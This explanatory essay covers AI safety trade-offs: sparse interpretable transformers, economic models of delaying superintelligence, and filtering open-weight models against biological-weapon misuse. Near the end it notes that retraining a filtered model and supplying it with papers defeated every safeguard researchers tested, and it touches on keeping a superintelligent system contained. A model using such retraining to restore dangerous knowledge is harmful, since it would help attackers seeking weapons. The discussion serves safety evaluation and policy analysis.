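Safety limits also give power to whoever sets them. Matthew Petti of *Reason* magazine argues in *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe* (2026) that would-be regulators, including leaders of AI companies, want to leave the technology with "an unaccountable monopoly". He says banning uncontrolled research would keep the public from understanding AI and deny it the means to defend against harmful uses. His objection is strongest against closed access, where a company could turn away a critic or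 a competitor. It is weaker against filtering, because anyone can still download, study and modify a filtered model. An independent body could set the access rules and hear appeals, which would reduce the company's power but give some of it to the new body.

### Models that people can inspect

In an ordinary language model, each neuron connects to many others and helps with unrelated tasks, so researchers struggle to work out how the model reaches an answer. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models with far fewer connections (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

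Researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks in Python code, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could do it. These parts were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The part that closed quotation marks had nine connections. One neuron detected the opening mark, another registered whether it was single or double, and a later component copied that information to the end of the text.

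This understanding let the researchers predict mistakes. One model tracked nested brackets by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so they expected a long list to dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, both in that model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues found that reducing the number of nonzero weights in a model of a given size made it easier to understand but less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made it both easier to understand and more capable. The scores below are invented to show the pattern.

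| Model | Capability | Ease of inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Small, few connections | 3 | 7 |
| Small, many connections | 6 | 3 |
| Large, few connections | 5 | 8 |
| Large, many connections | 8 | 4 |

A large model scores higher than a small one with the same number of connections on both capability and ease of inspection, so the trade-off curve has moved outward. But someone building a large model must still choose between a capability score of 5 in a model that is easy to inspect and a score of 8 in one that is difficult to inspect.

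Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same capability, so a lab that spent its whole budget on one would get a less capable model than if it had trained an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier.

A lab could instead keep its capable model and train a sparse one to help explain it. Gao and colleagues built "bridges" that translate between the internal activity of a sparse model and an ordinary one. When they changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark. They suggest using this method on narrow but important subjects, such as deception. The lab would give up no capability but would understand only the behaviour it had chosen to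 study.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers can explain many of the nonzero weights in sparse models individually, unlike those in ordinary models. This makes sparse models more useful for inspection but does not reduce the computing power they need. Gao and colleagues also warn that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case, some of the conflict would remain however much computing power labs had.

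### The cost of delay

Delaying powerful AI to make it safer also postpones its benefits. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) examines how much risk those benefits could justify. In the 2023 working-paper version, Jones supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of human extinction each year. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption. The expected loss of life from another year of AI is therefore equivalent to losing 1% × 6, or 6%, of consumption. The gain is 10%, so continuing is worthwhile. At a 2% annual risk, the loss would be 12%, and it would be better not to start.

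As people get richer, extra money matters less to them, so they value a year of life at more years of consumption. If the extinction risk is 1% a year, they should stop when that value reaches ten. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's. If extra money loses its value slowly, a year of life is worth 6 + ln c, which reaches ten when consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years and brings a total extinction risk of 33%. If extra money loses its value faster, a year of life is worth 7c − 1, which reaches ten after only 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%.

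Jones also considers a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone at once or succeeds. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting in this gamble. In the last column, AI also halves the death rate.

| How fast extra money loses value | AI brings 10% growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 35% | 57% |
| Faster | 4.9% | 29% |
| Fastest | 1.9% | 26.5% |

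In the middle row, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1%, while longer lives would justify 29%. People soon have little use for more money, but years of life gained can directly offset years at risk.

These calculations leave out the option of waiting until safety research has lowered the risk. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses. A correction in August 2025 found that pausing is the best choice in some cases.

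*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful launch would give them 1,400. Launching then raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages out to about 40 years. Since this comparison doesn't show whether launching now is better than waiting a year, Bostrom then models delay.

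Suppose delaying launch for a year of safety work would raise the chance of success from 80% to 82%. In Bostrom's model, the average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying during that year.

| Chance of dying within the year | Chance of benefiting if launch is now | Chance of benefiting if launch is in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (young and healthy) | 80% | 81.9% |
| 2.5% (average) | 80% | 80% |
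| 10% (seriously ill) | 80% | 73.8% |

The delay makes almost no difference to the average person, but it helps the healthy and hurts the seriously ill. A politician who says that a delay gives "us" both safety and the benefits of AI is leaving out the people who die while waiting, because they get neither.

Bostrom adds that poor people should tend to prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain. This assumes they would share in the benefits. The claim that speed helps everyone can also be misleading, because it leaves out people who would face the risk without having agreed to it. Bostrom deliberately counts only people alive today, and notes that very long delays can be justified if future generations count too.

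For many of the risk levels Bostrom considers, the best plan is to move quickly to a system capable of superintelligence, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. Researchers would learn fastest once they had the real system to study, and the launch date would depend on their test results. This plan assumes that the developer can keep the system contained and that rivals don't launch first. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could drive work underground or into the military. It could also let better chips and methods accumulate, causing a dangerous jump in capability when the pause ended.

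Dasdan (2026) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that AI development can be a prisoner's dilemma. If it is, the company that reaches superintelligence first may be unable to risk Bostrom's pause without a common rule. But Dasdan's framework allows each developer only two choices, so it can't show whether milder restraint would be easier to sustain.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as mostly a case for acceleration, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter on LessWrong expected people to quote the paper's calculations in support of acceleration despite its disclaimers. The reply was that the paper examines only one component of a fuller moral view.

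If ordinary research or specialised AI greatly reduced death rates, fewer people would die during a long delay in developing more general AI. Governments could therefore let medical AI advance while holding back more general systems. But new treatments take years to test and distribute, so people who are dying now would still bear much of the harm from the delay.

### Four questions to ask about an either/or choice

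These questions can help to test a claim that two goals exclude each other, or that "we can have both":

1. Do the goals conflict by definition, within a system, over shared resources or through incentives?
2. What is the proposed option better than: the present, a blend of the two extremes, or each extreme on its own strongest point?
3. Who can choose that option, and whose consent do they need?
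4. How would anyone measure both goals, including who gains and who loses?

One claimed conflict is between releasing a model's weights and preventing its use for biological weapons. The conflict is partly a matter of definition, because nobody can recall an open model, and partly technical, because the same knowledge can help both vaccine researchers and attackers. Better filters may reduce the technical part, but developers still couldn't recall downloaded copies.

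A filtered open model is safer than an unfiltered one and just as open, though less useful for some biology. A closed model with the same filtering and good monitoring would be safer still. Developers can therefore make models safer than today's unfiltered open ones without giving up openness, but choosing between open and closed release still involves a trade-off between safety and openness.

A developer can filter the training data for its next model without waiting for others, and give up little by doing so. For a model it has already trained, it would have to train the model again. If another developer releases an equally capable open model trained on unfiltered data, attackers can use that one, so the full safety benefit requires every developer of such models to filter.

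Testers could measure the danger by comparing how far novices get towards a weapon with the filtered model, with an unfiltered one and with only a search engine. They should let some of the novices retrain the filtered model and supply it with scientific papers, because that combination defeated every safeguard O'Brien and colleagues tried. Biologists should also test the filtered model on their own work. If it helped novices no more than a search engine and biologists lost little, the developer could justify releasing it. If a few thousand dollars of retraining restored the dangerous knowledge, the developer would still have to choose between openness and safety.
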